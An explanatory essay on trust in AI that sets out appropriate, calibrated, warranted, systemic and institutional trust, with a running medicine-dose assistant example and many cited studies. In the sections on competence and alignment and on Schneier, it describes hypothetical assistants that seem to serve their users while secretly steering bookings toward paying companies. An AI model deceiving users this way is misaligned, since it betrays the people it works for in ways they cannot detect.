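# Appropriate trust, systemic trust and trust mediators in AI

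## What appropriate trust, systemic trust and trust mediators are

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to make themselves vulnerable to what an AI system does because they expect it to do what matters to them. Psychologists, engineers, sociologists and philosophers study it. Earlier work often asked how to get people to trust machines more, while many researchers now ask how much trust a given system deserves. Appropriate trust is trust whose level and scope match how trustworthy the system is. Systemic trust is trust people extend by default because of the institutions, brands and rules around a system, without evidence about the system itself. A trust mediator is a person, organization or technology that stands between the one who trusts and the one trusted, and supplies grounds for the trust.

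People who ask an AI assistant how much of a medicine to take may trust it for different reasons. Some have tested it on doses they already knew. Others have tested nothing, and trust it because their hospital offers it or a well-known company makes it. This second kind of trust is systemic. Whether either kind is appropriate depends on whether the assistant gives sound doses.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

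Most writers on AI borrow their definition of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party" because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control what the other does. Someone who asks an AI about a medicine dose is vulnerable because a wrong answer can injure them and they usually cannot check it.

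Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but no employee will trust that boss with bad news. Employees may also cooperate with a colleague they distrust if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.

They also distinguished being willing to take a risk from actually taking it. On their model, a person compares their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation, and takes the risk only if the trust is greater. A user might therefore follow the assistant's advice on cough syrup but ring a pharmacist about a blood thinner, even though their trust in the assistant is the same in both cases.

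This is why researchers distinguish trust from reliance, which means acting on a system's output whatever one's attitude to the system. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes how either can occur without the other. Users may think a system trustworthy and still decline its advice on a particular task, or they may follow its output because their organisation's procedures leave them little choice. If a ward requires nurses to use the dose assistant, an observer would learn very little about a nurse's trust by counting how often the nurse follows it. Survey answers can also mislead. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about as much after advice from either.

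Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. It is the extent to which the system will actually do what the person trusting it expects. According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge trustworthiness on three grounds.

- **Ability** is the set of skills that lets a party perform within some specific domain.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive.
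- **Integrity** is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable.

The three can vary separately. In their example, a mentor may be expert and honest but have no attachment to a junior colleague, and so may use the colleague's admission of a mistake in whatever way helps the company. A devoted mentor who does not understand the company can also do real damage. Ability is confined to narrow areas, so asking whether you trust someone always requires asking what you trust them to do. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, make the same point about machines: people may expect accurate medical advice from a medical system without expecting accurate legal advice from it. This is why the definition of appropriate trust includes scope as well as level.

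Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply to machines. Many philosophers hold that real trust requires a partner with good will or a sense of obligation. On this view, people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. Duenser and Douglas mention the reply that people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) instead limits its account to automation to which users attribute intent. Everett and colleagues leave the philosophical question open but observe that people treat AI systems as things one can trust. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon".

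For the dose assistant, the division between technology and supplier seems more useful. Ability means getting the doses right. Benevolence and integrity depend largely on the company, for instance on whether it earns money by steering users towards certain drugs, or whether it publishes the errors it finds. Even a user who wants to judge the assistant on its merits needs to know something about the organisations behind it.

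The three grounds in the 1995 model are perceptions, which can be wrong, so Everett and colleagues separate actual from perceived trustworthiness. A system can have either without the other. Technical standards tend to require verifiability as well. Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications*, quote a standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". An assistant that always gave the right dose, but that nobody could check, would not meet that definition, though it would be trustworthy on the plainer definition above.

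### Fit and source

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies and offered a formal definition. Trust is appropriate when the trustworthiness a person believes a system to have (T) equals its actual trustworthiness (TW). The person overtrusts the system when T > TW and undertrusts it when T < TW. Overtrust exposes people to preventable harm, as *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) points out, while undertrust denies them the benefits of systems that work.

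Comparing a user's trust with a system's trustworthiness requires a common scale, and one definition in the review uses likelihood. If the assistant gives the correct dose 95 times in 100, a user's trust is appropriate when the user expects it to be right about that often.

This kind of agreement between a person's level of trust and the system's trustworthiness is called calibration. Trust can be well calibrated overall and still be misplaced on particular tasks. Suppose that one question in ten concerns a child, and that the assistant gets half of those questions wrong and every question about adults right. It is still right 95 per cent of the time. A parent who expects 95 per cent accuracy on every question has a well-calibrated view of the assistant as a whole but badly overtrusts it when asking about a child. The parent's trust lacks resolution, which is how finely a person's trust varies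 with the system's reliability from task to task.

"Appropriate" describes how well trust fits its object, regardless of where the belief came from. "Systemic" describes the trust's source, so trust can be both, either or neither. The table shows the four combinations for users who all trust the dose assistant to the same high degree.

| Source of the user's trust | The assistant gives sound doses | The assistant gives unsound doses |
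|---|---|---|
| The user has tested it | Appropriate trust, with evidence about the assistant | Overtrust: the tests missed the fault |
| A hospital or known company offers it | Appropriate trust that is also systemic | Overtrust that is also systemic |

A pharmacist who has tested the assistant on forty adult doses and found no error has real evidence for trusting it, but still overtrusts it if it confuses milligrams with millilitres in children's syrups. A patient may have tested nothing and trust the assistant by default because the hospital offers it, and that trust is appropriate if the assistant is sound. Testing improves a person's chances of trusting appropriately but does not guarantee it.

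Trust can also turn out to be deserved by luck. It is called warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would fall if the system became worse. Jacovi and Miller formalized this idea for AI. Mehrotra and colleagues add that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. In their example, a shopper believes a website because of its polished design. If the site happens to be honest, the belief is correct, but the site's honesty didn't cause it. A patient's trust in the hospital's assistant could be like the shopper's if the hospital signed a contract and never checked the doses. The patient's trust could also be warranted indirectly. If the hospital's pharmacists check the assistant and would withdraw it on finding errors, its soundness helps cause the patient's trust, even though the patient knows nothing about how it performs.

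People may also distrust an assistant by default, refusing a sound one because of what its maker or the health service has done before. By the equation, this is undertrust. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) warns against treating all such refusals as mistakes, since people who have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion may have rational grounds for distrust, whatever principles a system formally complies with. The warning applies most strongly when the grievance is relevant to what the person needs from the system. A hospital's history of careless treatment is some evidence of how carefully it chose its assistant, though weaker evidence than a test of the doses would be.

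Researchers use these terms inconsistently, so two experiments that both report on "appropriate trust" may have measured different things. Duenser and Douglas treat "calibrated" and "warranted" trust as the same thing. Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish them, and reserve "calibrated" for trust that a person has corrected over repeated use. One study in their review measured appropriate trust as the fraction of tasks on which participants followed the model when it was right or rejected it when it was wrong, which is strictly a measure of reliance.

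### Systemic trust and its neighbours

Mayer and colleagues modeled one particular party's trust in another and excluded trust in a social system. In their model, trust can come before evidence because some people have a greater propensity to trust, which shapes how they treat anyone they know nothing about. Systemic trust also depends on the surroundings. A cautious person may accept a hospital's AI assistant and refuse an identical one from a company they have never heard of. Researchers use the term trust transfer when trust in one object carries over to another, as it does here from the hospital to its software.

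Some systemic trust may not count as trust in the strict sense. Mayer and colleagues adopted the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust. People have confidence when they never consider the alternative, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon, and trust when they see a risk and accept it. By that standard, a patient who has never imagined that the hospital's AI assistant could be wrong has confidence in it. People commonly call both attitudes trust, and the broad sense of systemic trust includes both.

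Sociologists use an older term, "system trust", which goes back to Luhmann, for trust in the working of sanctions and safeguards, above all the law. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) applies the idea to AI and distinguishes it from trust in the organisations that produce or use AI. It treats the institution as the wider set of rules that those organisations must follow and the means of enforcing them. Someone who uses the dose assistant because they recognise the maker's brand has systemic trust in the broad sense but not system trust. A user who has never heard of the maker but assumes that the authorities would keep a dangerous product off the market has both.

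*Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Ergonomics in Design*, uses "systemic" in yet another sense. It argues that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly, and proposes that all components of the sociotechnical system around an AI mediate trust in it: the people, the technology, the work, and their interactions. A forerunner, Dorton's *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), analysed cases in which other people's interactions with an AI affected a user's trust in it, beyond any effect of endorsement or reputation. "Systemic" here refers to the range of things that shape trust and does not imply an absence of evidence. For example, a nurse who trusts the assistant less after watching colleagues re-check its answers shows systemic trust in this sense, though that trust is no longer a default.

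*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) uses another name, "structural trust", and illustrates it with airline pilots. Passengers' confidence depends on the system that trains pilots and investigates incidents, so the institution is part of what they trust. The paper defines trust as willingness to delegate once someone has assessed and bounded the risk, and argues that structural trust cannot make up for a badly underestimated risk. This definition is stricter than trust by default. Most passengers have not assessed the risk themselves, and their trust is well placed only because others have.

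### Two uses of "mediator"

Those others are mediators in one of the two main senses of the word. In their work on communications networks and robots, Fettweis and colleagues observe that people delegate their trust decisions to organisations that label products as trustworthy, and trust those organisations to have the technical skill to judge. Outside assessors of AI, such as auditors, evaluators and certifiers, are mediators of this kind. They examine a system or its developer and report to others. Such reports fit the 1995 model of Mayer and colleagues, who suggested that early in a relationship, before people have much direct experience of each other, they may learn about the other party's integrity from third parties.

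The other sense comes from *Mediated trust* (Bodó, 2021), which uses the word for technologies that produce trust between strangers. A home-sharing site, for example, gathers reviews and profiles so that a traveller will sleep in a stranger's flat. A blockchain, a shared digital ledger with rules written into its code, limits what the other side can do. Machine-learning systems analyse large amounts of data to suggest which people or sources to deal with. Bodó doubts that anyone can establish whether these technologies deserve trust themselves.

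For Bodó, the technology mediates trust between people or institutions. When a certifier examines a dose assistant, by contrast, the certifier mediates trust in the technology. AI can be either the mediator or the thing to be trusted. A program that ranks doctors for patients is a mediator, but a certifier might also examine it. The hospital in the running example is a mediator too, because its name gives patients a reason to trust the assistant. How good that reason is depends on what the hospital did before offering the assistant.

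The word "mediator" has two other uses that can cause confusion. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* applies it to workers who interpret, contest or compensate for an algorithm's output, such as a pharmacist who catches the assistant's errors before they reach a patient. In statistics, a mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another.

Writers who accept most of these definitions still disagree about what people should do. Some think each user's trust should match the system's reliability, while others think trust should rest on institutions. A third, more sceptical view, which Bodó's work supports, is that trust mediators cannot themselves be shown to be trustworthy. A fourth is that people should check AI systems instead of trusting them. Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact: whether people's trust changes with a system's reliability, whether signals given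 during use help people trust the right answers, and whether outside assessors and labels make trust better justified.

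## The view that each user's trust should match the system's reliability

Supporters of this view hold that people should trust an AI system as far as it is reliable and no further. The idea comes from engineers and psychologists who studied pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation* and gave the idea its standard form.

Lee and See were concerned with two opposite kinds of failure, which they call misuse and disuse. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the ship's automated navigation malfunctioned, and it drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Persuading people to trust automation more might have helped the mills, but it would have made accidents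 like the ship's more likely. Lee and See therefore advised designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust".

Researchers still argue for this aim. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) traces it to 1980s ergonomics research and recommends it for today's technology, which is more complex and less transparent, and which people are adopting under outside pressure. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) criticise the approach but call it the dominant framing of research on decisions made with AI.

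### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See assess trust by its calibration (how well it matches reliability overall), its resolution (how finely it follows differences in reliability) and its specificity (which functions and moments it applies to). With high functional specificity, a person trusts particular functions to different degrees. A nurse might trust the assistant to calculate a dose from typed figures but not to read a photographed prescription. With high temporal specificity, trust also follows moment-to-moment changes in reliability, so the nurse would be warier while the hospital's drug database is offline. Trust with low temporal specificity responds only to long-term changes.

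Mehrotra and colleagues express the match between trust and trustworthiness as an equation. They treat appropriate trust as a belief, separate from intentions and actions. A nurse can therefore judge the assistant's trustworthiness correctly and still act against that judgment, for instance because time is short on the ward.

People cannot be expected to match their trust to a system's reliability exactly, so applications of the idea need some tolerance. *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system for studying trust while people use an AI, subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. It treats the user as well calibrated if the gap is within a set threshold. Suppose both estimates run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.1. If the user's trust is estimated at 0.9 and the machine's trustworthiness at 0.7, the user overtrusts the machine, and the system displays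 a warning and sends a corrective prompt to the language model. Designers can lower the threshold for riskier uses.

A single number may be too simple a measure of trust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025), 1,485 people rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems on a standard questionnaire. Their answers fitted two separate qualities, trust and distrust, better than a single scale from one to the other. If that is right, a patient could trust an assistant's knowledge while distrusting it for other reasons, and the difference between a single trust score and the system's reliability would not show this. Scharowski and colleagues also point out that distrust of an untrustworthy system is as warranted as trust in a trustworthy one, though researchers study it far less.

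### Trust that trustworthiness causes

Jacovi, Miller and two colleagues require more than a match between the level of trust and the system's reliability. They begin with risk, because on their account a person with nothing to lose is not trusting at all. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score is vulnerable because a wrong score can lead to a default, and the officer's attitude counts as trust only if the officer realises the score could be wrong.

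The next step is to state what the person trusts the system to do. Jacovi and Miller call this a contract, which may be explicit or implied. A contract might be to give correct answers, protect privacy or treat groups of people equally. A dose assistant could fulfil one contract by giving correct doses and break another by disclosing patients' questions. Contracts also depend on context, because a medical model may do well on cases like those it was trained on and badly on rarer ones.

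Jacovi and Miller conclude that trusting a model's correctness means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its mistakes. They imagine a model that chooses between two options and is right half the time, which is no better than chance. If its errors are random, nobody has grounds to trust any of its answers. But suppose an explanation shows that the model is right much more often about some groups of loan applicants than others. Its overall accuracy is still 50 per cent, but a loan officer can now trust its answers about the groups it gets right more often.

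A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system with respect to the contract if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk that it can't. The trust is warranted if the system's capability causes it, meaning that changing the capability could in principle change the person's trust.

Suppose a patient correctly expects the dose assistant to be right 95 per cent of the time, but only because the app has an elegant layout. Like the shopper's trust in the polished website, this trust is appropriate without being warranted. Jacovi and Miller explain that a good layout and a good model can occur together without one causing the other, because a company with a large budget can pay for both. Suppose the company then switches to a cheaper model that is right 70 per cent of the time but keeps the layout. The patient still expects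 95 per cent. Another patient might have reached the same figure by tracking how often a pharmacist confirmed the assistant's answers. After the switch, that rate would fall and this patient would trust the assistant less.

Jacovi and Miller cite a real example, a study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

Taken literally, the causal test is rather easy to pass. Even the patient who liked the layout would presumably stop trusting the assistant if it started recommending a hundred tablets at a time. It makes more sense to treat warrant as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Miller do in the experiment they propose. They would measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, then measure trust again and treat the size of the change as the amount of warranted trust.

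Trust can also respond to the system and still be at the wrong level. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of someone who has little trust in a nearly perfect system and only slightly more in a perfect one. This person's trust rises when the system is better, but it is far too low in both cases. The strongest form of the view therefore requires trust to have both the right level and the right cause.

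Jacovi and Miller describe two ways trustworthiness can cause trust. One produces intrinsic trust, which a person gains by understanding how the system reaches its answers and finding that this agrees with their own idea of sound reasoning. A pharmacist could gain it by seeing that the assistant adjusts a dose for body weight and kidney function. A patient who doesn't know how to work out a dose could not, however simple the display, because they have nothing to compare the method with.

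Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, much as people trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be results from actual use, performance on test sets (collections of questions with known answers), or the opinion of an expert who has examined the system. This trust is justified only if the evaluation is sound, and the cases evaluated have to resemble those the user will face.

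### Why an accurate average is not enough

Trust can have the right average level and the right cause and still lead to poor decisions. Suppose a user asks the assistant 100 questions. Sixty are about common medicines, and it gets 95 per cent of them right. The other 40 are about unusual combinations of medicines, and it gets 55 per cent of those right. Working alone, the user would get 70 per cent of each kind right.

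| What the user does | Correct on 60 common questions | Correct on 40 unusual questions | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts none of the assistant's answers | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Accepts every answer | 57 | 22 | 79 |
| Accepts answers on common medicines only | 57 | 28 | 85 |

The assistant is right 79 per cent of the time overall. A user who believes this, and knows that they are right 70 per cent of the time alone, has good reason to accept every answer. Their average trust is accurate, and it might well fall if the assistant got worse. But by accepting every answer, they get six fewer right than if they had relied on their own judgement for the unusual combinations, where they do better than the assistant.

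This user can get those six answers only because they have something better to fall back on. A patient who would get just 40 per cent right alone, and has nobody else to ask, should accept the assistant's answers on unusual combinations too, since they would otherwise get only 16 of the 40 right. How far someone should rely on a system therefore depends on their alternatives as well as on the system, so comparing trust with trustworthiness does not settle it.

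Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the comparison with the user's own judgement into a formal measure. Their baseline is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always following oneself, which is 79 in the example. Their benchmark is the score of an ideally rational person who chooses between the two case by case, which is 85 if the person can base the choice only on the kind of question. The difference of 6 is the most that combining the person and the AI can add. They divide a real user's shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

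A user might accept 60 of the 100 answers, as the best policy does, but pick them at random. This user can expect about 75 correct answers, roughly ten fewer than the best policy gives. The user accepts the right number of answers, so all of the loss is discrimination loss. The example is slightly simplified, because Guo and colleagues count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree.

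The same example illustrates their complaint about the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting the AI's answers when they are correct and rejecting them when they are wrong. The user does worse than the assistant would alone, which suggests too little reliance. Yet the user also accepts about 13 wrong answers, which is too much reliance under that definition. Researchers who use it could easily try to fix the wrong problem.

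Following a system exactly as often as it is right does not help either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) modelled the accuracy people can reach at each rate of following an AI, and found that the range of possible results is widest when that rate equals the AI's accuracy. For example, if an assistant is right on 79 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a user accepts 79 of its answers, the user could get all 100 decisions right by rejecting the 21 wrong answers, or only 58 by rejecting 21 correct ones.

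Recent papers therefore pay more attention to individual cases. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, effective help in high-stakes settings depends on users recognising when a system is more or less reliable and adapting to it, rather than on shifting their average trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This is a demanding ideal, since a person who could always tell would have little need of the advice. Guo and colleagues' benchmark seems fairer because it requires only the best choice given what the person can see.

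### Decisions without a known right answer

These calculations assume that somebody knows the right answers. Benk and Sokol accept the approach for well-defined problems but argue that researchers have applied it far beyond them. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to believe the tool about the distance, but that doesn't mean the decision was good. Waiting, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker might have been better.

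Benk and Sokol say that calibration assumes a correct answer to compare the AI's output with, a stable standard for judging the AI, and a fixed set of goals and options. Any of these can be missing. For instance, an AI system may change what its user wants, and with it the standard by which the user should judge the system. They make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues' framework, which they argue works only once the decision problem is settled.

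Defenders of the view could answer part of this with the idea of a contract. The tool was trustworthy about distance, but the hiker also trusted it about which way to go, which the view already counts as a mistake about the scope of trust. This answer is weaker when people cannot state the right contract in advance. If the hiker never thought of shelter, knowing exactly how accurate the tool was about distances would not have brought it to mind. The view suits the dose assistant well because experts usually agree on a safe range for a medicine dose. It is less suited to the case of a patient who asks an AI whether to begin a treatment that may prolong life but make it harder to live.

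### Competence and alignment

So far, reliability has mostly meant giving correct answers. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) think users have more to judge when an assistant plans and acts for them, for instance by making bookings and payments. They distinguish competence (having the skills to do what people expect) from alignment (fitting the user's values and interests). They also argue that users trust the developer as well as the assistant.

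Their account has four conditions. The assistant must be capable of doing what it is supposed to do and be aligned with the user. This requires the developer to have the competence to build a capable assistant, and the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned one.

An assistant can meet the first condition and fail the second. In an example from Manzini and colleagues, a user thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit them, but it is designed to favour flights and hotels from companies that have paid for privileged access. Every booking might be valid and every hotel comfortable, so a user who, like the patient with the pharmacist, tallied the assistant's mistakes would find nothing wrong. To discover the problem, the user would have to know which offers the assistant passed over or how the developer makes its money.

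Misalignment can also be accidental. A well-meaning developer might train a medical assistant on an internet forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses, and its advice could then sound convincing but be unsafe. Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, acknowledge that developers have commercial reasons to align their products with users' preferences, but also commercial aims that may conflict with users' interests.

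The developer also matters because assistants change. Manzini and colleagues warn that people who know an older version may underestimate the capabilities an update has added, including harmful ones such as using more personal data to influence them. A record of good answers is evidence about the version that gave them, but whether the next version will be as good depends largely on the developer.

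Jacovi and Miller leave the developer out of their model. They treat trust in an AI system that comes from trust in its developer as indirect trust between people, and say their causal definition does not apply to it. This keeps the theory simple but leaves an awkward gap in an account of commercial assistants. The causal test could perhaps be extended by asking whether a user's trust would fall if the developer became careless or began selling privileged access to its users.

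Undertrust is also a problem on this view. Manzini and colleagues expect distrust to be concentrated in certain groups, such as older people and communities that earlier technologies have disadvantaged. If AI assistants are aligned with these groups' interests, refusing to use the assistants could widen existing inequalities, especially where an assistant controls access to healthcare or government benefits.

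### What users can observe

The main objection to the view is that ordinary users cannot observe how trustworthy a system is, so they cannot match their trust to it. Someone who takes the dose an assistant recommends and feels fine does not know whether the dose was right. Even if a pharmacist checked every answer, the user would be slow to learn how reliable the assistant is. An assistant that gets one dose in 20 wrong has about a 60 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right, if its errors are independent.

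Users can observe even less about a system's alignment. Manzini and colleagues point out that developers know much more than users about how an assistant works, what it optimises for and which safety checks it has undergone. Lee and See themselves say that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation is impractical, so people need trust most when they are least able to check whether it is well placed.

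People then tend to judge by what they can see. Lee and See cite an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which websites' credibility depended heavily on features such as a fast response, a listed physical address and photographs of the organisation. In another study they cite, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. Trust based on such features does badly on the causal test.

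Holders of the view reply that users can judge trustworthiness indirectly, from evidence that depends on it, and that designers can provide some of this evidence. Lee and See recommend showing users how the system has performed in different situations, revealing its intermediate steps, explaining its purpose and training people in what to expect. They call automation "trustable" if it supports well-matched trust in this way, and "trustworthy" if it performs efficiently and reliably. Making a system more trustworthy can make it less trustable, because the best-performing methods may be very hard to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler and less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, since people can judge more accurately when to use it.

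In the 100-question example, the assistant could display its past record on each kind of question. A user who saw that it had correctly answered 57 of 60 questions about common medicines and 22 of 40 about unusual combinations could reach 85 correct answers without understanding how the assistant works. Researchers have also tried to help users match their trust to a system's reliability by showing explanations and confidence scores for individual answers.

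Manzini and colleagues give a more philosophical reply, distinguishing two senses in which trust can be justified. Either the trusted party is trustworthy, or the available evidence makes it reasonable to think so. They say that the first is what ultimately matters but that people can only act on the second. They therefore call for evidence about the assistant's design and the developer's practices, as well as evidence from third-party governance. Such evidence reduces the need for trust, though they describe it as a signal of trustworthiness, not full proof.

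These replies only partly answer the objection. The equation still works as a standard for researchers and designers, who can measure a system's accuracy and compare users' trust with it. It is much less useful to users as an instruction, because they have only the evidence that reaches them. Much of that evidence comes from the developer, which also designs the screen and can choose which results to show. The replies are most convincing for tasks like routine dose calculations, where someone can check the answers often and soon, and least convincing about alignment, where a user might never find out which hotels paid.

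In practice, many users will have to depend on an expert who has examined the system. Jacovi and Miller count this as one form of extrinsic trust. But they consider what makes an expert trustworthy to be a question about trust between people, and they do not try to answer it in their account of trust in AI.

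## The view that trust should rest on institutions

Supporters of this view agree that ordinary users cannot judge AI systems for themselves, and argue that users should be able to trust a system by default because somebody competent examines such systems and has the power to stop harmful ones. The idea comes from sociologists who wanted to explain how strangers can deal with one another in large societies.

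### System trust and expert systems

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that trust simplifies an unmanageably complex world. Nobody can plan for everything that might go wrong, so people act as if many possible futures will not happen. Lewis and Weigert (1985) explain in *Trust as a Social Reality* that, on Luhmann's account, the basis for this trust changes as societies grow. In a small community, people know one another, and a betrayal would hurt both sides. In a large society, people constantly deal with strangers and do not have time to find out about each one, so they depend on system trust. They can buy an appliance from an unknown salesperson or sell a house to a stranger without assessing that person's character, because the manufacturer offers a warranty on the appliance and the state will enforce the contract for the house.

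Luhmann later preferred the word "confidence" for this attitude, as Morgner (2013) notes in *Trust and Confidence*. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (1988, electronic edition 2000), Luhmann argues that people need confidence, not trust, to take part in the economy or politics. They cannot opt out of money or government, so they have nothing to decide. If they lack confidence, they can only "feel unhappy and complain about it". They still need trust for choices within the system, such as where to invest, and a loss of confidence can discourage those choices. Luhmann's example is wealthy Brazilians who put their money into superfluous apartment buildings rather than industry.

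A patient may have no say in whether a hospital uses AI to decide the order of its waiting list, but can choose whether to ask an AI assistant about a dose. A patient who doubts that anyone controls the hospital's use of AI may not ask, even if the assistant is reliable.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens (1990), in *The Consequences of Modernity*, describes something similar as trust in expert systems, meaning the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise people's surroundings, not a type of computer program. Giddens goes upstairs at home without fear while knowing very little about how architects and builders work. His faith is less in the builders than in the knowledge they apply, which he cannot fully check. This faith has some support, because such systems usually work and because regulatory agencies license machines and monitor the standards of aircraft manufacturers.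 But it always goes beyond the evidence, since people who completely understood a system would have no need to trust it.

Giddens rejects Luhmann's view that trust requires a conscious choice between alternatives. For Giddens, trust is usually a continuous state, and so a type of confidence. On this account, a patient who has never thought about whether the hospital's software could fail still trusts it.

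People meet expert systems through representatives, at what Giddens calls access points. A doctor's solemn manner and a cabin crew's cheerfulness reassure people about knowledge they cannot examine. Giddens suspects that the crew's calm reassures passengers about as much as statistics on air safety do. Experts also keep their mistakes out of sight, since patients who knew about every error on the ward would trust the staff less. A nurse who recommends the dose assistant is an access point. The assistant's calm, courteous prose may reassure patients in the same way, but it is equally calm when the dose is wrong.

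### Institutions for AI

*The Sanction of Authority*, by Bran Knowles of Lancaster University and John Richards of IBM, applies this sociology to AI. It focuses on members of the public, who are mostly subject to AI without having chosen to use it. The standard model of trust has three stages: a person forms a belief about how trustworthy a system is, decides whether to accept the risk, and acts. Knowles and Richards argue that the public cannot do any of these well. Most people lack the expertise to assess even one AI system, and nobody could monitor all the systems that affect them. People cannot easily weigh risks they do not understand, some of which fall on society as a whole. Often they cannot refuse to be subject to AI either, so companies do not lose customers when the public distrusts their systems and have no pressure from that distrust to improve.

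Knowles and Richards conclude that the public does not need to trust individual AI systems, but does need to know that someone with the right skills has the resources to examine them and the authority to enforce a decision about them.

To provide this assurance, an institution needs three structures, which Knowles and Richards take from Giddens. The table shows how they apply to a hospital and to AI.

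| Structure | In a hospital | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Signification: signs with a shared meaning | A white coat identifies a doctor | Agreed evidence that a system is fair or safe, in records that auditors can interpret |
| Legitimation: norms, which sanctions reinforce | A medical board disciplines doctors who break its rules | Ethical principles turned into rules, with past decisions as precedents |
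| Domination: power over things and people | The board can take away a doctor's licence | Outside auditors with the legal power to act against a system |

Each structure can fail. If every company defines "fair" differently, the public learns little from the word. Norms lose legitimacy when people break them without punishment. An auditor who understands a system perfectly cannot protect anyone without power over its maker. In 2021, Knowles and Richards saw an "avalanche" of ethical principles but little guidance on how to follow them. Laws on discrimination and product safety already covered AI in principle, but they were hard to enforce, partly because people often cannot tell when an AI system has treated them unfairly.

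Knowles and Richards's main practical proposal is better documentation that outside auditors can use to judge whether a system is acceptable. Developers had begun to record a system's training data, testing and intended use, but mostly for their own staff and other companies. Knowles and Richards consider internal ethics boards and self-certification useful but insufficient, because the public would still depend on each company's good will. They do not want the public to depend on a regulator's good will either, so the regulator also needs checks on the people who hold power within it.

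Enforcement also has to be visible. A regulator could protect patients from a harmful dose assistant by quietly shutting it down, but announcing the shutdown would also show people what the rules are and that somebody enforces them. Knowles and Richards call it "facework" when an institution's representatives show through such conduct that the institution works.

They think that explaining an AI's inner workings to the public would have the opposite effect, since it implies that individuals must check the system themselves. They offer no experiment to support this, and it seems doubtful for the dose assistant, whose users may well want a reason before they take a tablet. The argument is more convincing for people who never chose the system. A loan applicant who learns how a credit-scoring model works still doesn't know who judged it good enough to use, or why.

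### Services that people take for friends

In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of trust. He describes interpersonal trust as trust in someone's character and intentions, supported by morals and reputation. Social trust, in his account, is the expectation that strangers and organisations will behave reliably, and it depends mainly on laws and security technologies. Someone can ask a friend to take a package across town or pay the post office to do it, but only the paid service can grow into a worldwide delivery network. Social trust also has drawbacks, because rules that apply to everyone have to ignore much of each person's situation and can come to include prejudice.

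Schneier argues that people regularly confuse the two kinds of trust and treat companies as friends when they are services. Companies encourage the mistake with mascots and chatty social media accounts. Schneier expects AI to make it worse, because people will talk to assistants in ordinary language and tell them intimate things. Such an assistant could seem to work for its user while secretly serving its owner, like the holiday-booking assistant that Manzini and colleagues describe. Developers choose to make assistants seem human-like, and could make them look more like search engines instead.

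Mistaking an assistant for a friend matters because a friend may look after someone's interests where no rule requires it, while a company, in Schneier's view, behaves only as well as the law and its reputation force it to. Users who make this mistake credit the assistant with what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence, when they should be asking what would happen to the company if it cheated them.

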